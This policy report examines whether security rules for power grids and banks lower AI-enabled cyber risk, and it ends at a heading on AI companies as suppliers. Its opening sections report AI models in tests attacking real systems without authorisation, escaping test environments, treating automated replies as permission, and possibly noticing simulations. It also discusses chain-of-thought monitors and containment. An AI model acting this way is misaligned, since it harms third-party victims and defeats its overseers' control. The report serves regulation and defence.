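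In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests. When AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

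A rule requiring a clear instruction would be easy to justify, because giving one takes almost no effort. The rule would not be enough by itself, because a developer that ran such a scenario a thousand times could still expect about 80 attacks even with that instruction. Astra often requested permission before attacking, and sometimes treated an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval. If a person had answered, some of those attacks might have been stopped. AISI also cautions that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, which could explain part of its behaviour.

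The evidence conflicts on whether newer models behave better. In Anthropic's three cases, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after identifying its target as probably real, while a newer research model stopped. In AISI's simulations, the newest OpenAI model attacked most often. Three incidents are too few to show a trend, and AISI's simulations cover only one developer's models. A regulator should therefore not count on the problem disappearing as models improve.

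### Could it reach a grid or a bank?

No grid or bank is known to have been disrupted this way. The published accounts describe stolen data and credentials, not power cuts or halted payments. Anthropic has not named its three victims, so one of them could be a bank or a power company.

The models were trying to pass tests, and most power companies have nothing that would help them do that. A model could still attack a power company by mistake. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs. An exercise about an invented electricity company could go wrong in the same way. Claude mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the attackers in Poland also found basic weaknesses at wind farms.

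From there, the model would need to reach the control network before it could affect the power supply. It could then destroy equipment by accident if it mistook a live substation for part of an exercise. Claude destroyed equipment by accident in Forescout's experiment, but no case is known of a model doing so at a live substation.

An attack could more plausibly reach many institutions at once through shared software. If the volunteer had accepted Mythos 5's code, anyone who installed the project's next version, including banks, might have received it. The 2026 cases are good evidence that a model under test can break into a poorly protected organisation, but much weaker evidence that one could cause a blackout or stop a payment system.

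### Limits on testing and internal use

The simplest rule would require developers to keep models off the internet during tests unless they can justify a connection. That would have prevented AISI's incident and, with proper checks, Anthropic's July cases. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose models gained access despite such a restriction. The rule would also make tests less realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up.

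Anthropic adopted this limit voluntarily. It now isolates hacking tests by default and checks before each one that the environment is sealed, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An automatic monitor now blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases.

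Monitoring helps when isolation fails. OpenAI calculates that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. The company now requires such monitoring when it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

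Rules could also address why models behave this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* objects to calling the OpenAI models "rogue" because the word shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the models. Anthropic accepts that its containment failed but also blames the models' recklessness. To study the cause, it trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Better training might therefore prevent some attacks, but an inspector can check a network connection much more easily than thousands of training exercises.

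California's SB 53 already covers some internal use of AI models. Large developers must also address catastrophic risks from models they use themselves in their published frameworks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. The EU AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear whether it covers a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

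### Reports, assessors and lawsuits

Incident reports have already proved useful. Anthropic checked its old records because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and two victims learned of break-ins they had missed. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's case might meet that test, but Anthropic's July cases probably would not. The EU's code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

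A better rule for banks and power companies would require a developer to tell the victim within a day or two of finding any unauthorised access, regardless of the damage. The victim could then change its passwords before a criminal used the same weakness. The rule should also require the developer to search its records, since it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

Outside assessors can check whether a company's account is complete. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic and AISI have also asked METR for reviews. The companies arranged these assessments themselves. Under the White House accord, auditors are to be hired by the end of December, but this is also voluntary.

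Rules also need to cover outside testers. Anthropic's July cases involved an environment run by Irregular, a security company that helps test its models, and AISI is a government body. A law that applied only to developers would cover neither. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same isolation and monitoring. A statute could make that commitment a condition of access and apply it to government testers as well.

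Liability also suits this situation better than it suits ordinary misuse, because a developer whose own test caused a break-in can't argue that the attacker would have used another model. Hacking laws generally require intent, so a bank would probably have to sue for negligence. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so customers whose payments were delayed might not be compensated. The threat of a lawsuit would still give developers a reason to pay for isolation and monitoring before an accident.

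### Stolen models

Weak security at an AI company can also let a thief copy a model's weights and then use the model as freely as an open-weight one. Running it would take expensive computers, so a state or a rich criminal group would gain the most.

Limits on who may use a model provide little protection if its weights are easy to steal. A theft would immediately end the defenders' head start, whereas an attacker without a stolen model might have to wait several months for an equally capable open-weight one.

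Model weights are large files, so developers can slow their theft by limiting outbound traffic. A model as large as Kimi K3 fills about 1.4 terabytes, which takes 31 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. A limit of one megabit per second extends that to about 130 days, giving staff far more time to notice. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights. It began this work in April, before its incidents came to light.

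SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU Act requires adequate cybersecurity. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to see what stricter rules might look like. It sets out three ways to enforce common standards and a fourth that relies on cooperation.

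| Approach | Who is covered | Main means of enforcement | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, government break-in tests, penalties, suspension | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside audits, loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Outside audits, loss of certificate | Medium to low | Low |
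| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that cooperate | Market pressure | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the three enforcement schemes on AI companies. Only the government standards are likely to be strict enough to stop foreign states. That difference matters most to a power company, because foreign states are the attackers most interested in grids. The government standards would need an act of Congress. Approval for federal use could start sooner, through purchasing rules, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government.

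Mitch and colleagues wrote before the July incidents, when the obvious intruder was a person or a foreign state. The government's break-in tests should now also use the developer's own strongest model as the intruder. Similarly, Anthropic already asks its outside testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before an evaluation begins.

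## Do security rules for power companies lower the risk?

North America has had mandatory cybersecurity standards for its high-voltage grid since 2008. They protect equipment regardless of the tools an intruder uses, but they can fail if they don't cover the equipment under attack or if companies implement them poorly.

### How the North American standards work

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded non-profit, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. In the United States they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and FERC can order NERC to change them. Six regional bodies do most of the auditing. FERC's own staff also audit several companies a year. They request documents, interview employees and inspect equipment, according to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability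 Audits* (2025). FERC keeps these audits confidential and publishes only an anonymized summary.

Each company grades its control systems by how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. A device counts if misusing it would affect the grid within 15 minutes, even if the company has a backup.

| Grade | Typical systems | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that run large parts of the grid | The medium duties, plus extra ones such as a hands-on search for vulnerabilities every three years |
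| Medium | Power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more, major substations, control centres for 1,500 megawatts or more of generation | Separate control networks, multi-factor login for remote access, background checks, regular patch reviews, recovery plans |
| Low | Everything else in the high-voltage system | Basic access limits and an incident plan, with checks on remote users and detection of malicious traffic to follow |

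Most systems are in the low grade, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The order approved the extra duties for this grade because attackers could take over many small systems at once. Together, thirty 100-megawatt plants produce twice as much power as the smallest power station in the medium grade.

The law allows fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines have been much smaller. NERC's best-known CIP penalty, in 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, whose revenue that year was about $25 billion. The fine was about 0.04% of that revenue, although the cost of fixing the problems and the embarrassment may have mattered more to the company.

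### An intruder with a stolen password

An engineer working from home may need access to a substation's controls. If logging in takes only a password, anyone who steals it can get in too. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the attackers used legitimate credentials to operate breakers. For medium- and high-impact systems that people can access from outside, the CIP standards require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device the engineer carries. They also require the connection to pass through an intermediate computer, so the engineer's laptop doesn't connect directly to the control network.

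When a login also requires a second factor, a stolen password alone fails, whether a person or an AI stole it. If AI lets a criminal group steal ten times as many passwords, but a second factor defeats 95% of the attempts to use them, the group gets in half as often as before either change. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an ordinary protection could outweigh a large gain in an attacker's productivity.

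Attackers can also bypass the login by exploiting a flaw in the remote-access equipment. The security company Dragos reports in *Electric Year in Review Threats and Defensive Priorities* (2026) that 73% of the incidents it handled involved exploited remote-access systems or reused credentials. One group exploited flaws in a widely used remote-access product within 48 hours of their disclosure and passed its access to another group. A second login factor would not have stopped this exploit. Separate networks still help, because an intruder who breaks into the office network has to find another way to the breakers. At Monterrey, a good password on that route was enough to stop the intruder.

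The new low-grade duties are weaker. Companies will have to check who is logging in remotely, but not with a second factor. NERC's January 2026 plan for the standards recommends starting work soon on requiring one, according to slides from Texas RE (2026), one of the six regional bodies. Tammer Haddad objected in a comment on the new standard that it requires companies to detect intruders but not to respond to them. FERC replied that companies already need an incident response plan. That is true, but a plan may do little if nobody is on duty when an alarm comes in at night.

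### What the standards leave out

The CIP standards generally apply to equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more, and to generators above a certain size. Federal law excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage lines and substations that bring electricity to homes. The three Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 were distributors, so a similar attack in the United States could mostly hit equipment the standards don't cover. States can set their own rules for distribution. Texas passed a law on utility cybersecurity in 2019, according to ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the state's grid.

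Small generators can matter a great deal when one company controls many of them. FERC found companies that operated more than 500 small resources, such as solar installations and batteries, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts). Each averages about 3.4 MVA, too little to matter alone, but an intruder in the shared control centre could switch off as much generation as a large power station produces. Under the standards, this combined capacity counts when a company grades its control centre, but some companies had left the small resources out of their calculations.

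Suppliers are mostly outside the standards too. A power company must consider security when it buys control equipment, but NERC can't inspect or fine the manufacturer. A utility that buys one controller a year has little power to demand a patch. Large data centres are another gap, because if many disconnected at once, they could upset the balance between supply and demand. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from the US think tank IFP, asks FERC to have NERC write CIP standards for these data centres.

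NERC acknowledges much of this. One of its vice presidents, Soo Jin Kim, told the American Public Power Association that low-grade systems, outside operators and newly registered solar and battery plants are now critical to running the grid. She considers it a security risk that the medium and high standards don't cover them.

### The 2026 audits and AI tools

FERC's staff published their latest audit findings on 13 October 2026. Most of the companies' protections met the mandatory requirements, but the auditors found problems in how companies decided which requirements applied. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, describes some new solar, wind or battery plants that were selling electricity before their owners had registered them or graded their control systems. One company delayed registering for more than a year because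 it was waiting to finish every phase of construction.

The second problem was shared control. In two cases, a parent company or contractor ran several companies' power plants from one control centre. Together the plants met the threshold for the medium grade, but nobody had added up the megawatts, and each company had rated its own systems low. An intruder in the control centre would have faced the weaker protections while gaining control over all the plants. Better code or a stronger firewall would not have corrected the rating mistake.

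The auditors' third finding was that companies generally controlled AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but managed the tools' access in different ways. Companies increasingly use these tools in networks that the CIP standards cover. The standards require a company to authorise anyone who can reach its control systems or sensitive information about them, and to withdraw that access when it is no longer needed. An AI assistant complicates this if it can read a network diagram and show it to an employee who has no permission to see it.

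Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* argues that approving an AI tool once isn't enough, because the supplier can later add features, connect it to more data or replace the underlying model without the utility requesting anything. A tool that could only summarise manuals in March might be able to send commands by June. The article recommends a new review after such changes. An opinion post on Energy Central goes further and argues that AI agents should never control or monitor the high-voltage grid, because nobody can audit a language model conclusively. A ban on control is easier to defend than a ban on monitoring, because small utilities could use help with monitoring and a false alarm is less dangerous than a false command.

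### Europe's broader coverage

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers electricity distributors as well as producers, transmission companies, storage operators and firms that combine many small resources. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. For the most important companies, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Duke's 2019 revenue, 2% would be about $500 million.

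NIS2 selects companies mainly by size, which is a poor guide to how much they matter to the grid, since a firm with ten employees might control hundreds of solar sites. The EU's separate network code on electricity cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, is closer to the American approach. National authorities identify companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border electricity flows and divide them into two grades, with stricter controls for the higher grade. Authorities are introducing the code in stages, so it has had little time to affect attacks.

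National governments had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into their own laws. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them, including Poland, that they had not finished. The attacks on Polish wind farms that December are therefore weak evidence of whether NIS2 works, but they support enforcing its requirements, because the farms lacked basic login protections.

Europe's Cyber Resilience Act also places duties on manufacturers, most of which start in December 2027. Makers of connected products will have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. This could help a small utility more than another duty on the utility itself. But control equipment often stays in use for much longer than five years, so the benefit will depend partly on how long manufacturers support it.

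### Is there evidence of fewer incidents?

No publicly confirmed cyberattack has caused a blackout in North America, either before or after the CIP standards took effect. The absence of such blackouts since then therefore can't show that the standards lowered the risk.

Attacks on this scale are so rare that even a large benefit from the standards would be hard to detect. If North America would average one cyber blackout every ten years without the standards, and the standards halved that rate, the chance of a decade with no blackout would be 61% with them and 37% without them. A decade without a blackout is therefore only weak evidence that the standards work.

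Smaller incidents are more common but also hard to interpret. In March 2019 an attacker exploited a known flaw in an American company's firewalls, making them restart repeatedly. The company briefly lost contact with several wind and solar sites, but no customers lost power. The company had not installed the available update, and the patching rules didn't apply to its systems because they were in the low grade. The case suggests that the lower standards leave a weakness, but one incident can't show how often the higher standards prevent such attacks.

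Since 2020, FERC and NERC have withheld details of CIP violations to keep them from attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies that break the rules suffer more intrusions. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the standards apply across the high-voltage grid. Local distributors are exempt, but they differ from the covered companies in size, equipment and how attractive they are as targets for foreign states.

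Researchers could use frontier models to get better evidence without waiting for attacks. They could build two copies of a utility's network, give one the low-grade protections and the other the medium ones, and run the same model against both many times. This would show which requirements slow an AI intruder down, though not how real companies behave. Regulators could then extend those requirements to smaller systems first.

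### Does compliance displace security?

Critics say that companies learn to satisfy auditors instead of stopping intruders. Security staff spend time collecting records, and a company may avoid useful technology because it isn't sure how to prove compliance. The rules can also lag far behind ordinary practice. Virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several, has been common in offices for about two decades, but FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a full set of CIP revisions for it only in March 2026.

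Even the modest low-grade standard requires substantial paperwork. FERC estimates that it will cost a small company $33,938, including $14,938 (44%) for documentation. A utility may also have to report the same incident to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. This reporting may fall to the same people who are trying to remove the intruder.

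Supporters reply that an auditor can't check a protection without records, and that voluntary advice hasn't eliminated default passwords. A mandatory standard also helps a utility's security staff get funding, because regulators more readily let a company recover required spending through its prices. The objection is therefore stronger against documentation requirements than against specific protections such as a second login factor, which an auditor can test in minutes. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting one incident report for all agencies and testing more protections directly.

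### Patching equipment that can't stop

For medium and high systems, a company must check for security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk some other way. A company can therefore follow the rule and leave a flaw unpatched for 70 days, or longer under a plan. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* reports that in 2025, public exploits for flaws in industrial systems appeared a median of 24 days after disclosure. Attackers were already exploiting about 4% of the flaws at the time of disclosure.

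AI makes it harder to keep controllers patched because it finds more flaws. Consider a power station that can patch its controllers only during one planned outage a year. If flaws turn up evenly over the year, each stays unpatched for six months on average. With five serious flaws a year, the station has an average of 2.5 unpatched at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the average rises to 7.5, even though the staff patch as often as before. To return to 2.5, the station would have to shut down for patching every four months.

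Finding more flaws makes it easier for attackers to learn what is wrong with the equipment, even though the flaws were already there. *Claude Mythos Preview*, published by WaterISAC, the US water industry's information-sharing body, warns that the time between finding a flaw and using it has fallen to hours. That fear is reasonable for software connected to the internet, but an isolated controller is harder to reach even after an exploit exists.

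AI can also help write the patches, according to Power Magazine, which cites the Linux Foundation's experience. This could shorten the vendor's work, but the owner would still have to wait just as long for an outage to install them. If no vendor supports a controller, a new flaw in it doesn't trigger the 35-day rule. The company would have to deal with the flaw through the vulnerability assessments that the standards require at least every 15 months.

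A better rule would set patching deadlines by how easily an intruder can reach the equipment. Remote-access systems might need a patch within a day or two, since attackers have exploited them within 48 hours. An isolated controller could wait for the next outage if the company blocked unnecessary connections and monitored the rest. FERC approved an updated standard for monitoring inside control networks in August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, but companies will introduce it in phases. Until they finish, some intruders who get past the outer barrier may go unnoticed.

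### Money and skills at small utilities

Round-the-clock monitoring takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. Many small utilities have fewer than five people in their whole IT department. If each analyst costs $150,000 a year, a team of five costs $750,000. Thirty utilities sharing that team equally would each pay $25,000 a year.

Small utilities get little federal money for cybersecurity. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $250 million over five years for rural and municipal utilities, which is about $18,000 a year each if spread evenly over roughly 2,800 of them. Haddad asked FERC to recommend a federal task force to develop shared services for small utilities, but FERC declined because the request was outside the scope of its decision. The June executive order promises local utilities AI security tools, but these will help little if nobody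 there has time to act on the findings.

### The information-sharing law

Utilities can also protect each other by sharing warnings. If one finds an intruder's address or malware, others can block it before they are attacked. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits for sharing such information with each other or the government (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The electricity industry's sharing centre belongs to NERC but keeps its work separate from enforcement, according to congressional testimony by Ball (2025). Without that separation, a utility might fear that reporting an intrusion would lead to a fine.

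The law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Utilities, banks and other industries have asked Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced another short extension in a bill to fund the government until 19 March. The law has already lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Paul is about to give up the chair, which may make a longer renewal easier.

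Utilities can still legally share warnings during a lapse, but their lawyers may want to review each one before it goes out. Even a two-day delay matters, because an attacker with AI could try to break into hundreds of utilities in that time.

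## Do security and resilience rules for banks lower the risk?

A large bank's supervisors can examine its security more often and more closely than NERC's auditors can examine a power company's. Each of the biggest eurozone banks has a standing team of supervisors from the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities. The team can request information at any time, inspect systems, order changes, and make the bank hold more capital if its controls are weak. European supervisors can also require a bank to hire testers to attack its live systems, and they have some authority over its main technology suppliers. A grid regulator usually can't order such a test or inspect the company that makes a utility's controllers.

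### DORA and the British time limits

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and other financial firms. It makes a firm's directors responsible for the risks from its computer systems. The firm must look for weaknesses and fix them, test its backups and plan how it would leave an important supplier. It must also send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it.

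DORA also requires a bank that restores data on its own systems to use equipment separate from the system that failed, so an intruder who still controls the old system doesn't automatically control the new one. The bank must also check the restored records for errors, which could reveal balances that the intruder falsified before the backup.

In Britain, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) require banks to list the important services they provide to customers, such as cash withdrawals. For each service, a bank must set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it could allow before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. It must then test whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible events, including a cyberattack. Banks had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their limits.

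Suppose ransomware destroys all 2,000 of a bank's servers, and its staff can rebuild 20 an hour. A full rebuild would take 100 hours, or more than four days, so a bank with a one-day tolerance for a payments outage would exceed it. But if the bank knows in advance that payments need only 200 of the servers, it can rebuild those first and restore payments in ten hours. The rule can therefore reduce the harm from an attack without making one less likely. However, each bank sets its own tolerances and could choose generous ones, although supervisors can challenge them.

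### Hired attackers

The Bank of England introduced supervised attack tests, known as CBEST, in 2014. A security company studies which groups are likely to attack a particular bank and how they work. Testers then use those methods against the bank's live systems while only a few employees know about the test. Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together, and the bank agrees with its supervisors what to fix. DORA requires institutions selected by the authorities to run similar tests at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack. The largest banks must use outside testers.

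These tests include a security team that has to notice the intruder and respond, which AISI's cyber ranges lacked. The Bank of England's anonymised summaries of CBEST results describe basic problems year after year, such as weak passwords, excessive access rights and poor detection.

As with the grid standards, it is hard to tell whether tested banks suffer fewer real intrusions, because supervisors keep individual results secret and the banks they choose to test are larger and more attractive targets than the rest. Repeat tests could provide better evidence. A bank would have improved if testers of similar skill needed twice as long to reach its payment system the second time, or if its staff caught them sooner.

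Three years is a long time between tests when attackers' tools improve this quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 200-fold between tests. A bank could test more often by running an AI attacker against a copy of its network, since a typical successful run on AISI's hardest range cost only $168. Human testers could continue to attack the live systems, because an AI model that exceeded its limits by mistake might stop real payments.

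### What the authorities did about frontier AI in 2026

Financial authorities were discussing AI and cyber risk before Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central banks, encouraged governments to address the emerging risks. Mythos made the matter more urgent, and in April 2026 US officials met the heads of large banks to discuss the threat. Anthropic later agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of financial authorities, on weaknesses the model had found, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

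Four public responses followed between May and August. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement. In July the ECB sent bank chief executives a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). The European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, then wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026).

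| Response | What was new | What restated earlier duties or advice |
|---|---|---|
| British joint statement, May | A shared official judgement that current models exceed a skilled practitioner's hacking ability | All of its advice to firms, as a footnote explains |
| ECB letter, 7 July | An action plan from each bank by 31 October, and a comparison of all the plans | The underlying DORA duties on security, recovery and suppliers |
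| European authorities' statement, 31 July | AI threats to feature in examinations of critical suppliers in 2027 | The duties on banks. Its list of suggested actions adds no requirements |
| FSB chair's letter, published 31 August | A call for governments to support safe release of AI models | The need for recovery plans and resilient suppliers |

The ECB's letter probably had the most direct effect, because it set a date and each bank's supervisors will follow up. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that the letter went to 110 banks. The ECB also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the urgent work. The delay is a sensible response to the complaint that compliance takes security staff away from their main work.

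The plans were due only in October, so it is too early to tell whether they make attacks less frequent or less damaging. Buch also told banks to promptly fix problems that supervisors had found in earlier inspections and tests. Some banks had evidently left known weaknesses unfixed, and another plan will help only if supervisors make them carry it out.

The British statement created no duty, but it told boards to consider their growing exposure from systems that vendors no longer support. A security chief could use that to get money for replacements. Nobody has published figures on how many banks changed their budgets because of the statement.

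### Fewer break-ins and shorter outages

Bank rules can lower risk by preventing intrusions and by reducing the harm from those that succeed. As an invented example, if rules prevented 20% of the attacks that would stop a bank's payments and halved the average length of the remaining outages, expected outage time would fall by 60%. If AI then doubled the number of attacks, expected outage time would still be 20% lower than before either change. Faster recovery therefore remains valuable even if AI makes more attacks succeed.

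There is little direct evidence that the rules prevent intrusions. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which covers many industries, found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability. CMS reports that this was the first time in 19 years that exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. The finding supports the authorities' emphasis on faster patching, but it doesn't show how often banks with better patching avoid a breach. Another 2026 figure, that 48% of breaches involved a third party, supports the authorities' attention to suppliers. The two categories can overlap, since an attacker may exploit a vulnerability in a supplier's software.

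Supervisors have tested recovery more directly. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack got past every protection and corrupted the databases of their core systems. It examined 28 of them more closely and had them carry out an actual recovery test. It concluded that banks had recovery arrangements but needed to improve them. This was a useful check on whether backups work, but most of the banks only answered questions, and the exercise didn't show how they would cope if many had to recover at once.

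Data on real outages are also hard to interpret. Nine large British banks and building societies told Parliament's Treasury Committee about 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, totalling at least 803 hours of disruption. The failures lasted about five hours on average, well within a tolerance of one day. But these were mainly ordinary technical failures, after which a bank can usually trust its backups and return to the previous version of its software. After a destructive attack, it may first have to work out which backups are safe to use.

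Bailey's letter addressed this harder case. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* that it called on banks to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything. To do this, a bank needs clean copies of its software, settings and encryption keys as well as its customers' balances. If it stores the keys only on the network that the attacker destroyed, it may be unable to open even an intact backup.

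Substitute services can also reduce the harm while a bank rebuilds its systems. Many American banks store daily copies of account data in a common format, isolated from their own networks, through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. The copies are meant to let customers regain basic access to their accounts even if a bank's systems and ordinary backups fail. Central banks can provide backup systems for payments between banks. The euro area has a separate one to settle the most urgent payments if its main system fails, but it can't replace the main system's full service.

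A backup payment route helps only if an attack doesn't disable it too. If the main and backup routes run on the same cloud service, a failure there could stop both. Banks therefore need to test the whole backup route, including how staff will log in and who will approve payments when the normal systems are down. Supervisors can require banks to practise this, and can organise joint exercises that no bank could run alone.

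### Patching fast without causing an outage

Banks have to patch faster as AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's financial stability watchdog, warned of a "collapse of defensive time buffers", according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*. But patches can also cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

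The British authorities want firms to fix flaws faster while limiting the operational risk. Buch likewise asks for rapid fixes that maintain stability. Neither says how many days a fix should take, which makes sense because the right speed depends on the system.

Suppose a hurried patch has a 2% chance of causing a four-hour outage, and a week of testing would remove that risk. On an internet-facing system, attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting the flaw during that week and causing a three-day outage. Waiting would cause an average of 0.72 hours of outage, compared with 0.08 hours for patching immediately. On an internal system, where the chance of such an attack that week is only 0.05%, waiting would cause an average of 0.036 hours. The bank should patch the first system immediately and test the patch before installing it on the second.

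The number of patches matters as well. A bank that makes 1,000 changes a year, of which one in 500 fails badly, has two bad failures a year. If AI helps vendors find so many more flaws that patches triple the number of changes, the bank will have six bad failures a year unless it gets better at making changes. In 2021, the FCA reviewed almost a million technology changes at financial firms and found that firms making smaller, more frequent changes had a higher success rate than those with long release cycles. Better management at those firms may explain part of the difference, but the finding suggests that firms can make changes quickly without becoming less stable.

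The European Supervisory Authorities suggest automating patches for high-risk systems, with automated tests beforehand and a way to undo the patches. A bank can also install a patch on a few machines first and continue only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had done this with its update, far fewer computers would have crashed.

Backups make the choice harder, because the same authorities want banks to work towards automated patching of backup and recovery systems too, but also to keep backups from sharing the main systems' risks. If a bank updates everything at once, one bad patch can disable both the main system and its backup, but if it leaves the backup unpatched for months, an intruder can use the old flaw to destroy it. A reasonable compromise is to update the backup shortly after the patch has worked on the main system, and to keep at least one copy disconnected from the network.

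### Supervising the suppliers

Banks can't patch their cloud providers' computers. The EU and Britain therefore let financial authorities oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms. In November 2025 the EU designated 19 of them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Britain designated its first four in July 2026 and five more in November. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that British oversight covers only specific services these companies provide.

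The EU's overseers can inspect a supplier and penalise it for refusing to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes to its security. If the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would be awkward to impose when hundreds of banks depend on the same cloud company, because leaving in a hurry could cause the kind of outage the rules are meant to prevent. The overseers also have few staff. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* mentions about 30 supervisors at the European authorities, or fewer than two per supplier, although national staff join the examination teams.

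British regulators can set and enforce rules for designated suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (Compare the Cloud) lists scenario tests, self-assessments and incident reports among the requirements regulators can impose. Suppliers have to send incident reports to affected firms as well as to the regulators. That could help a small bank, which might otherwise learn of a problem at its cloud provider only when its own payments stopped.

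In both regimes, banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, which discourages them from assuming that an official has already checked everything. A small bank has little power to change a global cloud company's practices, but regulators can ask for changes on behalf of every customer at once. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether suppliers have become safer, because the first British designations are less than five months old and the EU began its supervision only this year.

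### AI companies as suppliers

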